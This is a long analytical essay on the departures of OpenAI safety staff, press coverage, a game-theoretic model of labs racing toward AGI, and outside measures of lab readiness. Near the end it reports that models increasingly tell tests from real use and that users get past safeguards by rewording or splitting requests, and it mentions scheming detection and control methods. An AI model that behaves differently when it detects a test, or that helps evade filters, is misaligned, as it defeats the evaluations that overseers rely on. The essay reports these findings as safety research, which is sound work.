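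This argument gives good reason to expect that labs will do too little, but it does not show how far behind any particular lab was in October 2024. Brundage's judgement about the other labs is therefore the least supported part of his best-known sentence, though the labs' own documents made it plausible. Anthropic, for example, had warned a year earlier that meeting one of its higher safety levels might depend on unsolved research problems.

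### The gaps he described only to OpenAI's leaders

Brundage said publicly that he had told OpenAI's executives and board what he thought the company needed to do and where the gaps were, but he did not publish the details. The omission matters because the gaps are the part of his warning that outsiders could not work out for themselves.

Brundage very likely had specific gaps in mind, since general unease gives an adviser little to report. By October 2024, OpenAI's leaders had very likely heard from their own senior adviser roughly what important preparation was missing. If one of those gaps later caused harm, they could not easily claim that nobody had warned them.

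Reporters could check Leike's complaint about compute against OpenAI's pledge, but there was no published list of the gaps Brundage described. The gaps might have been in security, staffing, testing, or plans for a world in which AI does most of the work. They might have been broken promises or problems that no lab had solved. Brundage did not accuse OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework. Readers should not assume that he privately thought it had, and they can't know what the leaders did next.

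He had legitimate reasons to keep them private. A list of security weaknesses would help anyone trying to steal a model, and executives would stop confiding in an adviser who published his advice. Still, outsiders who wanted OpenAI to improve had nothing specific to demand. He thought people should be able to verify companies' claims about safety, yet readers had to take his own most important claim about OpenAI on trust.

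X user @renormalized drew a darker conclusion, which Obsolete quotes with approval. The user reasoned that Brundage would surely have new things to say about AI policy, so if he had finished telling the executives what to do, he must have seen that they weren't listening. This is possible, but Brundage said only that he had told them a fair amount, not that he had finished. An adviser can reasonably decide that the company now needs to act on his advice while the rest of the world still needs to hear it. Leaving to campaign for regulation would make sense if the executives had ignored him, but it would make just as much sense if they had listened and he thought the larger problem lay outside the company.

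### How far it was a charge against OpenAI

Much of the essay is friendly to OpenAI. Brundage said working there was essentially his dream job. He was excited to see the company "continue to ramp up investment in safety culture and processes", nearly the opposite of Leike's complaint that safety had taken a back seat. He wrote that companies and governments would not necessarily give safety the attention it deserves by default, but added that this was "not a comment specifically about OpenAI".

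He also advised people to work at OpenAI, in many or most cases. He especially recommended work on safety and security, but he supported building more capable models and products too, provided that the person used their influence to make the results safer. Someone who takes this advice may shorten R by improving the company's habits, but may also shorten T by helping it build AGI sooner. Brundage evidently thought the tradeoff worthwhile because regulation did not settle most of the important decisions about frontier AI, so employees had to make them. That lack of regulation is also a sign that the world was unprepared.

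His shorter message to colleagues, posted at the same time, is a little sharper. "We only have so much time to uplevel our culture and processes," he wrote, before the arrival of the "incredibly powerful AI capabilities to come". This suggests he did not think the culture was good enough yet. He told staff that OpenAI would not make the right decisions if they gave in to groupthink, and that they had an obligation to speak up when it was hard. He also expected decisions about internal deployment, the company's use of its own models before public release, to become more and more important. The Preparedness Framework's rule for releases does not obviously help if the risk comes from a model that OpenAI uses internally.

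Brundage criticized the whole industry, including OpenAI. He did not say OpenAI was worse than its competitors, and Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, points out that he did not say it was better either. His only clear complaint about OpenAI in particular concerned publishing. He disagreed more openly with its chief executive, Sam Altman, about China, though he did not name him. Altman was among the prominent people arguing that democracies had to win a race for advanced AI. Brundage thought this attitude made countries more likely to cut corners on safety, and could even make an attack on Taiwan more likely, because so many advanced chips come from there. He expected Western countries to stay well ahead, but thought autocracies had enough computing power and skill to build very sophisticated systems, so cooperation would be essential. Lovely thought this was perhaps the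 most significant part of the essay, but reporters paid it little attention.

### Warning about hype from outside the industry

Brundage thought AI was improving very quickly and that policymakers needed to act more urgently. He looked forward to saying so as an outsider, because he thought people often dismissed such claims as hype when they came from industry. The suspicion is understandable, since OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and an employee's warning that its technology will soon transform the world also implies that the technology is valuable.

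A few years earlier, Brundage had thought that forecasting AI was a poor use of effort. He had told effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, that many sensible policies didn't depend much on exactly when particular capabilities arrived. In 2024 he still thought many policies were worth adopting on any timeline, but he had changed his mind about forecasting because he had concluded that most policymakers wouldn't act unless they felt the matter was urgent. He compared this with the many pandemic warnings governments received before COVID.

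Brundage expected to lose some information about the newest systems when he left OpenAI, but he thought there was plenty of public information to justify urgency, and he did not think the labs were far ahead of what anyone could already use. If he was right, readers could test his case for urgency against public evidence, and his years at OpenAI gave him less of an advantage in predicting timelines than the headlines about a departing insider implied. He said he was puzzled that people in industry found it easier to take the prospect of AGI seriously when the public could use nearly the same models.

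He was also not fully independent at first, because OpenAI's offer of support was still open. He expected some people to dismiss him for his links to effective altruists and others to find him too sympathetic to industry. But leaving removed the most obvious objection, that he was advertising his employer's product.

### What the press kept and what it dropped

The passage is short, and ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* quotes nearly all of it, including the remarks about being on track and about the gaps, while most reporters quoted less.

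The Verge's *Departing OpenAI leader says no company is ready for AGI* (2024) includes the sentence about being on track but leaves out the part in brackets, so its readers learned that Brundage had left the question open but not that he thought the gaps were substantial. The Verge also wrote that commercialisation had "long concerned" him, and cited reservations he expressed in 2019 when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm. Obsolete printed his 2019 comment in full, including his statement that he had since come round to the idea.

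Meyer (2024), in Fortune's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, noted that Brundage took no overt swipes at his employer and complained about AI companies in general. Meyer reported Brundage's claims that no lab was ready and that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial, but left out the question of whether labs were on track to be ready. He also wrote that Brundage's job had narrowed over the years as OpenAI hired senior policy staff, and that losing his economists to Chatterji "may" have been a final straw. Brundage had not responded when the article appeared. Meyer's theory is compatible with the essay, but the reasons Brundage gave are enough to explain his departure.

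Al-Sibai's headline in Futurism turned the claim into one about OpenAI alone, though her article quotes the sentence about every lab and the world. Brundage had said he thought OpenAI's leaders would agree with him, but she wrote only that he had shared his outlook with them. She also suggested, based on his remark that AGI would not benefit humanity automatically, that he might not think OpenAI was being deliberate enough. He had directed that remark at governments, nonprofits and civil society as well as companies.

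In the Independent, Griffin (2024) made the world the subject of his headline, *The world is not ready for the next huge development in AI*. His article also mentions OpenAI but not the other labs. He kept Brundage's sentence about being on track and summarised the factors that would decide it, which hardly any other reporter did.

*Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI* (Rafieyan, Business Insider) left out the readiness claim and concentrated on publishing. It also has the clearest reversal of Brundage's meaning. Rafieyan wrote that Brundage had referred to a prevailing sentiment at OpenAI that speaking up has big costs and that only some people can do it. In his message, Brundage described this as an assumption behind some colleagues' kind remarks and disagreed with it, saying that people almost always overestimate the cost. His comment is still some evidence about the company, since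 enough colleagues seem to have thought this way for him to answer them in a farewell message, but he was trying to encourage them to speak.

Two other outlets attributed opinions to him that are not in the essay. heise reported that he was mainly opposing OpenAI's turn towards profit, a subject he did not discuss. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* reported that he had expressed serious concerns about the closure of his team, which he had described neutrally. It also attributed to him the claim that AI companies have strong financial motives to resist effective regulation. He had made the related point that private and social interests diverge, but The Decoder's wording is closer to the open letter that current and former AI company employees published in June. CNBC had quoted that letter further down its own report, which may have caused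 the mix-up.

| Report | Who is unready, in the headline | OpenAI's leaders would agree | "On track" is a separate question | The gaps are substantial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Verge | Every company | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Meyer (Fortune) | Nobody named | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Al-Sibai (Futurism) | OpenAI | Changed | Dropped | Dropped |
| Rafieyan (Business Insider) | Nobody named | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
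| NBC DFW (CNBC) | Nobody named | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| ITPro | Nobody named | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Griffin (Independent) | The world | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| heise | Nobody named | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| The Decoder | Nobody named | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

Only three of the nine headlines mention unreadiness, and each is about a different party. Six of the nine reports leave out the "on track" question, which makes Brundage sound more pessimistic than he was. The Verge and Griffin kept it but left out his remark about the gaps, which makes him sound less worried than he was. The two remarks are halves of one sentence and need to be read together.

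A week later Brundage was a guest on Hard Fork, the New York Times technology podcast, in an episode called *Billionaire Game Theory + We Are Not Ready for A.G.I* (2024). According to its summary, the episode would cover how ready his former company was for superintelligence, which is much more powerful than AGI, and whether listeners should keep saving for retirement. The retirement question was fair, since Brundage had written that AI might soon make early retirement easy.

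### Lovely's suspicions and his readers' replies

Lovely published the most detailed reading at the time in Obsolete, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting that today's AI methods will lead to AGI, republished it in his own newsletter. Someone who thinks AGI is far away can easily agree that preparation is unfinished, but has little reason to accept that it will be too late. Brundage's narrow claim could therefore appeal to people who disagreed about almost everything else. Lovely noted that the people who wished Brundage well after his announcement usually agree on very little.

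Lovely thought the resignation was another sign that "OpenAI, as we knew it, is dead". He quoted the "on track" sentence in full and called it a "less than reassuring clarification". He found it hard to believe that the timing had nothing to do with reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company to keep the money it had just raised. Brundage did not mention the restructuring, so this is a guess, but his words from 2019 give it some support. He said then that he was reassured about the for-profit arm partly because so many colleagues shared his concerns and the matter came down to culture. Lovely checked four papers Brundage had co-written with OpenAI colleagues in 2019 and 2020. Of the 29 authors who were at OpenAI when the papers came out, only five were still there. Lovely warned that five years is a very long time at a startup and that he might have counted some people twice.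 Even so, many of the colleagues who had reassured Brundage had probably gone.

Lovely slightly overstated the departures when he wrote, citing Fortune, that more than half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left in a few months. Goldman had reported "nearly half" in Fortune, based on Kokotajlo's estimate that the staff had fallen from about 30 people to about 16, a drop of about 47%.

Lovely accepted that Brundage might have few complaints, but also suggested that he might be holding back to avoid frightening safety-minded people away from OpenAI. Lovely pointed to Brundage's remark that decisions at OpenAI were largely up to its staff. The remark shows that Brundage cared who worked at the company, but someone with nothing to hide would care too, so it doesn't show that he was concealing anything.

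One of Lovely's readers, who had co-written an account of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, compared OpenAI with BP in the late 1990s. In this reader's account, BP had cut costs until nobody was left who could say no or warn senior managers, and three disasters followed, including an explosion that killed 15 people at a refinery in Texas City. The comparison fits OpenAI better on warnings than on the power to say no, because Brundage's team gave advice and nothing in his essay suggests that it could stop a release. When the team closed, OpenAI lost a group whose job was to tell its leaders about gaps, although the team's members and the board's safety committee could still do so.

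The other reader thought that OpenAI as people imagined it had never existed. Employees, investors and the public had shared a dream that revenue would arrive quickly enough to pay for a lasting commitment to safety. It hadn't, so the commitment didn't last, and the reader saw "no need to assume bad intentions anywhere". CNBC reported that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion. This explanation is consistent with Brundage's argument that ordinary incentives can lead to corner-cutting.

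### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI did not reply to Business Insider, but a spokesperson sent CNBC a statement, which NBC DFW carried. The spokesperson said the company fully supported Brundage's decision to pursue policy research outside the industry and was deeply grateful for his contributions. The spokesperson added that OpenAI was excited to learn from his work and confident that he would continue to raise the quality of policymaking in industry and government.

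The spokesperson did not mention readiness, the gaps or the closure of the team. When Leike left, Altman replied publicly the same day and admitted that there was a lot more to do. This time Brundage spoke for the leaders, writing that they would not find his claim controversial, and OpenAI did not dispute it. Companies usually wish departing staff well rather than argue with them, so OpenAI's silence does not prove that the leaders agreed. But a company that believed itself ready for AGI would have had good reason to correct a public claim that its leaders thought otherwise.

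## November 2024 to January 2025: Rosie Campbell, Steven Adler and the race between labs

Several people who had worked with Brundage resigned soon after he did. About a month later, Rosie Campbell announced on OpenAI's Slack that she was leaving, and then published the message in her newsletter. She had joined in mid-2021 to help write safety policies for the service through which outside developers use its models. She had also led the Policy Frontiers team, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.

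### Campbell's message

Campbell wrote that after Brundage's departure and the end of the AGI Readiness team, she could do more for safe and beneficial AGI from outside OpenAI. She had worked on tests for dangerous abilities, on rules for AI agents, and on whether AI systems might be sentient. She was glad that OpenAI had supported such unusual research, and sad that she could no longer see a place for it there. Her statement shows that OpenAI lost at least one researcher because of the break-up, but it is about her own work and does not show that the company was unready for AGI.

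Only one of Campbell's four pieces of parting advice was about readiness. She asked colleagues to take seriously the possibility that OpenAI's current approach to safety "might not be sufficient" for the vastly more powerful systems that could arrive this decade. She raised this only as a possibility, whereas Brundage had said outright that no lab was ready. One of the questions she planned to work on next was which gaps in safety, policy and governance mattered most.

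She also wrote that she was "unsettled" by some of the past year's changes and by the loss of many people who had shaped the company's culture. Futurism's *I've been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* noted that she did not specify the changes, and that the period coincided with the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. Futurism also said she left amid concerns about OpenAI's readiness for human-level AI, a stronger claim than any in her message.

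Richard Ngo, a governance researcher who reported to Brundage, had resigned from OpenAI in mid-November, writing that unanswered questions about the past year made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. In a later forum comment, he said that untrustworthy leadership was a significant factor in his decision but bad safety policies were not.

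### Adler's thread

Steven Adler also left in mid-November but did not announce it until 27 January 2025, in a thread on X. He had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, partly on the AGI Readiness team. He called his time there "a wild ride with lots of chapters", including tests for dangerous capabilities and the control of AI agents, and said he would miss many parts of it.

He added that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development these days". When he thought about where to raise a future family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would even make it to that point. This is the most personal part of the thread and the part that made headlines. He put his fear as a question and gave no date or probability, so it is not an outcome forecast.

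Adler called a race to AGI a very risky gamble with a huge downside. No lab had a solution to alignment, he wrote, and the faster the labs raced, the less likely it was that anyone would find one in time. He thought the labs were stuck in "a really bad equilibrium". Even if one truly wanted to develop AGI responsibly, others could cut corners to catch up, perhaps disastrously, and this pushed all of them to speed up. He hoped that labs would be candid about the safety regulations needed to stop this.

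Adler closed by asking readers which ideas in AI safety and policy were the most important and neglected. He was especially excited about control methods, which limit the damage an AI system can do even if it is misaligned; scheming detection, or catching a system that hides its real aims; and safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The first two are most useful while alignment is unsolved, so he evidently thought people could prepare before it was solved.

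### No solution today, and perhaps none in time

"No lab has a solution to AI alignment today" is a claim about the present that a lab could have refuted by producing a solution, but none did. OpenAI had said in 2023 that it had no solution for superintelligence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), which describes the debate inside OpenAI twenty months after the thread, still includes the view that no lab has solved alignment. The claim is weaker for existing models, which follow their makers' intentions much of the time, and there is no agreed test for a "solution". Cuthbertson's *OpenAI employee 'terrified' of AI pace quits ChatGPT creator* (2025) omits "today" from the quotation, which makes the claim sound more permanent than it was.

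The forecast that racing makes researchers less likely to solve alignment in time is much harder to check. If researchers had a 10% chance of solving alignment in any given year, their chance of solving it before AGI would be 65% with ten years left, and 41% if racing cut that to five.

But racing might also help them, since OpenAI has argued that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. If access to better models raised the yearly chance to 20%, researchers would have a 67% chance of success within the five years, slightly better than before. They would break even at a yearly chance of 19%. Adler is therefore right unless a race that halves the time also makes safety research almost twice as productive. He gave no evidence on this point, and he could have learned only a little at OpenAI about how productive safety research would be with models that did not exist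 yet.

### Two labs and a bad equilibrium

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, as a game with two labs and invented numbers shows. Each lab chooses to be careful or to race, and its payoff is its profit in arbitrary units.

| Lab A | Lab B | Profits (A, B), ignoring disaster | Chance of disaster | Payoffs (A, B) if disaster costs each lab 100 |
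|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 12, 12 | 0% | 12, 12 |
| Races | Careful | 20, 2 | 10% | 10, −8 |
| Careful | Races | 2, 20 | 10% | −8, 10 |
| Races | Races | 8, 8 | 15% | −7, −7 |

If the labs ignore the risk of disaster, each earns more by racing, whatever the other does. If B is careful, A earns 20 by racing and 12 by being careful. If B races, A earns 8 by racing and 2 by being careful. The same is true for B, so both race and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 12 each if both had been careful.

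Now suppose a disaster would cost each lab 100. If B is careful, racing earns A 8 more in profit but adds a 10% chance of disaster, an average loss of 10. A does better to be careful, so mutual care is now stable. Mutual racing is still stable too. If B races, A can reduce the chance of disaster only from 15% to 10% by being careful, which saves it 5 on average but costs it 6 in profit. Two labs that both prefer mutual care can therefore stay stuck in a race.

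With these numbers, the stable outcome is for both labs to race if each would lose less than 80 in a disaster, and for both to be careful if each would lose more than 120. Between 80 and 120, either outcome is stable.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh found the same three regions in a much fuller model. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. The risk of disaster is zero until the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, then grows with the gap. Pacing, or slowing down to stay level with safety research, can be an equilibrium if the effective hazard of racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Racing is an equilibrium if that hazard is at most (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit,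 and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, so both pacing and racing are stable. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival never slows, the leader earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing from the start. If safety research advanced at nine-tenths of top speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and much smaller dangers would be enough to make firms pace themselves. Funding safety research can therefore both reduce the danger and make restraint easier to sustain.

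### What has to be true for Adler to be right

Adler's argument depends on a lead being valuable. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made a similar argument about competition and safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which they wrote at OpenAI, but warned that companies entering a market late often do better than the first. They said their analysis covered more pessimistic scenarios. If a lab that raced against a careful rival earned 13 instead of 20, a disaster that reduced its payoff by just over 10 would be enough to make mutual care stable.

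It also needs the danger to fall partly on other people, or the labs to doubt each other, and Brundage had argued that both are true. Labs that trusted one another and knew a disaster would destroy them all would be careful without a regulator. But a lab might count only its own loss of 40 in a disaster where the public loses thousands. It would then race against a careful rival, because it would gain 8 in profit and lose 4 on average.

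The pressure on a responsible lab is less obvious. A lab that counted the public's losses as its own would be careful in this game even if its rival raced, because holding back would lower the chance of disaster from 15% to 10%. For Adler's "pushes all to speed up" to apply, such a lab has to think holding back achieves little. If the chance were 15% whether one lab raced or both did, the responsible lab would give up 6 in profit by holding back and make nobody safer. It might also think it could do more good by staying ahead and using its lead to work on safety or influence regulation.

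Some competitors may dislike each other's success so much that shared danger does not restrain them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. In this model, "enmity" is how bad a firm considers a rival's victory compared with disaster. A firm with enough enmity sees little difference between the two, so it has little reason to avoid disaster by letting a rival win.

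Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, which predates their pacing study, quote an exchange at Davos in January 2026 that gives some evidence of how the labs' leaders see the race. Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If they meant it, they prefer mutual care to racing ahead of a careful rival, but lack assurance about the others. Their statements are weak evidence, though, because a chief executive who would secretly cheat has every reason to say the same.

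### Agreements, fines and inspections

When racing is the better choice whatever the other lab does, a promise to be careful is worthless, because each lab gains by breaking it. A government would have to change the payoffs. If the labs bear none of the harm from a disaster, each gains at most 8 by racing, so a fine of 9 would stop both if they were certain to be caught. If inspectors caught only half the offenders, the fine would have to exceed 16. This is the strongest case for the regulations Adler asked for, and it shows why they depend on inspection.

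When mutual care is already stable, the labs need confidence in each other more than they need punishment. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, each lab should be careful when it thinks the other has more than a one in three chance of being careful. That is a low threshold with one rival, but there are more than two labs. If a lab thought each of four rivals had an independent 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all four would be careful would be only 41%.

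Hidden progress makes this harder because, in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a firm that sees only its rival's released systems discovers cheating late. If safety advances at half of top speed, a firm that hides its work for six months can gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed development before the rival can respond. At moderate levels of danger, pacing collapses if detection takes too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay.

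Faster detection does not always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, Fudenberg and Koh found that a firm also loses less by waiting and stopping second if it learns quickly of its rival's decision. At intermediate levels of trust, more transparency can therefore prevent an early stop, although even faster detection makes one possible again. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, a newsletter by an Anthropic cofounder, summarized the lesson as "trust, but verify" and compared it with nuclear arms control.

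Adler developed his argument in this direction after the thread. According to the list of posts in Adler (2025), in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, in April 2025 he proposed a minimum testing period for frontier models, so that safety work would not put a company behind its competitors, and argued against relying on a "race to the top". A minimum period reduces the reward for cutting corners because a lab cannot gain time on its rivals by testing for less than the minimum.

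In May, Adler (2025) argued in *Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition* that reaching AGI first would not end the competition between the United States and China, because a Chinese system that could disrupt American nuclear command even occasionally would still be dangerous. Each country has an interest in stopping the other from developing some kinds of AI, but it would need to confirm that the other had stopped. Adler said that methods for this "verifiable non-development" were very understudied. The same methods could help the countries avoid the race. One reader objected that China would never agree to yield. Adler replied that the alternative was to build powerful AI only through an international collaboration.

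Others doubt that the two governments can get that far. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published an argument that binding agreements are probably impossible for now, but that each country can reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other does. That works for precautions worth taking alone, such as securing a country's own models, but not for slowing down if slowing down helps a country only when the other does it too. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, published a commentary that goes further than Adler, arguing that racing would be against both countries' interests even if neither were ahead. Shaya Zarkesh took up the race argument again in late 2026.

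### The week of DeepSeek

Adler posted his thread on the day the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors. DeepSeek had released a model that seemed to match the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'* suggested that Adler was referring to DeepSeek when he wrote about others catching up, though he did not name it. Adler had resigned ten weeks earlier, so DeepSeek cannot explain his departure, but it probably helps explain why so many people read about it.

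Altman's reaction that Monday was close to what Adler had described. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said OpenAI would move up some of its releases. Eight months earlier, he and Brockman had written that it was fine for safety to delay releases. Altman did not say that the earlier releases would get less testing, and they need not. Still, a competitor had led OpenAI to speed up within days. DeepSeek's success also suggests that a lead can be short-lived, which ought to make racing for one less attractive.

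The press mostly reported Adler's fear alongside the views of well-known experts. Nolan quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who had told the Financial Times that the AGI race was "a race towards the edge of a cliff" and that even the chief executives taking part saw a significant probability of human extinction. NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development* cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, who put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. Cuthbertson cited a 2022 survey in which, he wrote, most AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at 10% or more.

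Of the three, only Russell's remark is about racing. The probabilities suggest that Adler's fear was not unusual, but they are also judgements, and they do not show that competition makes the danger worse or that labs cannot escape the competition. None of these reports tested the equilibrium argument or quoted anyone who disputed it.

BGR asked why Adler had not stayed to help protect humanity from inside one of the most important AI companies. Adler did not explain this in the thread, but he may have left for a reason that follows from his argument. If competition pushes even a responsible lab to speed up, one more careful employee can do little about the pace, while someone outside can campaign for rules that bind every lab. A careful employee can still make a particular model safer, though, and Brundage had advised people to work at OpenAI for that kind of reason. Adler may also have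 left simply because he had lost his team only weeks earlier.

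## 2025 and 2026: attempts to measure whether labs and governments were ready

When Miles Brundage wrote in an October 2024 essay that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, OpenAI was the only lab he knew from the inside. Outsiders have since tried to measure parts of the labs' readiness directly. The broadest attempt is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute published the first edition seven weeks after Brundage's essay.

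### How the AI Safety Index works

For the newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven academics and governance experts graded nine companies from A+ to F after the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators. These include whether a company runs controlled trials to measure how much its model would help someone cause harm, and whether independent experts can test a model before release. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (six), current harms (nine), safety frameworks (four), existential safety (four), governance and accountability (four), and information sharing (ten).

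The staff used company documents, research papers, test results and press reports up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a survey on subjects that companies seldom discuss in public, such as whistleblower protections. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it. Elon Musk's xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and France's Mistral did not.

Reviewers graded only the domains they knew about, against a fixed standard rather than against the other companies. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall grade.

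Existential safety is the domain that most directly measures readiness for AGI. It covers how well prepared a company is to manage extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Its four indicators are the company's published strategy, its monitoring and control of models it uses internally, its own safety research, and its support for outside researchers. The other domains include topics such as watermarks, user privacy and military contracts, which matter but reveal little about readiness for AGI. Existential safety makes up only a sixth of the overall grade. Anthropic scored 2.66 overall in July 2026, so it would have kept its C+ (2.3 or higher) even with a zero for existential safety.

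The table gives the overall grade first and the existential-safety grade second. The earlier grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *AI Safety Index* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | C, D+ | D+, D− | D+, D |
| July 2025 | C+, D or lower | C, D or lower | C−, D or lower |
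| December 2025 | C+, D | C+, D | C, D |
| July 2026 | C+, D+ | C, D+ | C, D |

Overall grades rose in the first year and then levelled off. Existential-safety grades hardly changed. OpenAI rose from D− to D+, and every other company in the December 2024, December 2025 and July 2026 editions got an F.

Small changes between editions mean little. Only four of the first edition's seven reviewers were still on the panel in 2026, and panels this small let one reviewer shift an average. If four people grade a domain and one of them moves from a D to a C, the average rises by a quarter of a point, which is most of the distance from D to D+. Anthropic's rise from D to D+ in 2026 is therefore poor evidence of progress.

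The low level of the grades is better evidence. In July 2025 the institute called the industry "fundamentally unprepared for its own stated goals", and in December it wrote that every company it reviewed was racing towards AGI without any explicit plan for controlling or aligning it. By July 2026 the reviewers gave the labs credit for some work, including Anthropic's classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, and Google DeepMind's commitments to monitor its models. They still judged the efforts "entirely inadequate". Much of the labs' research tries to detect misbehaviour by examining a model's internal workings or reading its written reasoning. The reviewers objected that "detection is not prevention", and a lab that catches its model scheming still has to know how to stop it.

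### What the grades are worth

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said in the press release that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Two reviewers, David Krueger and Sneha Revanur, run their own advocacy groups.

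The institute's opinions also affect the indicators. One indicator rewards companies for endorsing an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. Another indicator rewards companies for filling in the institute's survey. Both are among the ten indicators for information sharing, so with equal weights they would together make up a thirtieth of the overall score, or about 0.14 points at most. They do not affect the existential-safety grade.

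The reviewers' outlook probably matters more. Someone who expects AGI to be manageable could read the same documents and give a C where these reviewers gave a D. But an A would be much harder to justify, because they would have to point to a lab that had published a convincing plan.

A second objection is that the index grades paperwork. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warned that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. The institute largely agrees, saying that it often cannot tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little, cannot check companies' claims, and may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture. Grades can therefore be too low for labs with good secret safeguards and too high for labs that exaggerate. The evidence may also be getting worse, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report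 2026* found that frontier labs were disclosing less and that independent tests did not always confirm what developers reported.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. This complaint is reasonable for the current harms domain but much weaker for existential safety, because a customer's controls cannot replace a developer's strategy for aligning AGI.

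The index therefore supports Brundage's claim that the labs were "not ready now" and extends it to companies he knew only from outside. It doesn't estimate how much work remains or how soon AGI will arrive, so it can't show whether any of the companies is on track to be ready.

### Protecting the models from theft

The institute could not grade how well labs protect their model weights, because labs rarely disclose what they do. RAND, an American research organisation, had published a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each of its five security levels describes the strongest attacker that a lab could probably stop:

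- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt;
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders;
- SL4: routine operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, most of them run by states;
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations.

The security level a lab needs depends on who wants to steal its model. SL3 may be enough while a lab's best model is a useful office assistant, but leave the lab badly exposed once it has a model that can break into foreign networks. A lab can therefore become much less ready even if its security stays the same.

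Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security rules in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company said the rules should protect the model's weights from most non-state attackers but not from the most sophisticated state ones, which is about SL3 on RAND's scale and short of SL4. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend security for models that gain particular dangerous abilities. The framework commits the company to working toward those levels but does not certify which level it has reached.

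Outsiders can't verify either company's position, and some are pessimistic. In December 2026, Wiblin said in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Chinese government could well be stealing weights from American labs, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. This is his judgement, not a documented theft. If he is right, the labs' other safeguards protect much less than they seem to, because anyone who steals the weights can cheaply train those safeguards away.

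### How reliable the safeguards are

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second large international review of AI safety research, to which more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the experts had the final say over its contents. This makes the report harder to dismiss as the work of campaigners.

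The experts found that safeguards had improved but were still unreliable. It had become harder to make a model produce harmful material, though users could sometimes still do it by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. The experts recommended using several safeguards together. If three filters each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand will get past all three. But filters built in similar ways often share weaknesses, so a wording that fools one has a good chance of fooling the others, and more attacks will get through.

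The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. This was a more serious finding for readiness because both of the 2023 safety frameworks depend on tests. The margin that Anthropic built into its tests protects against a model that improves quickly between them, but not against one that behaves differently because it has noticed the test.

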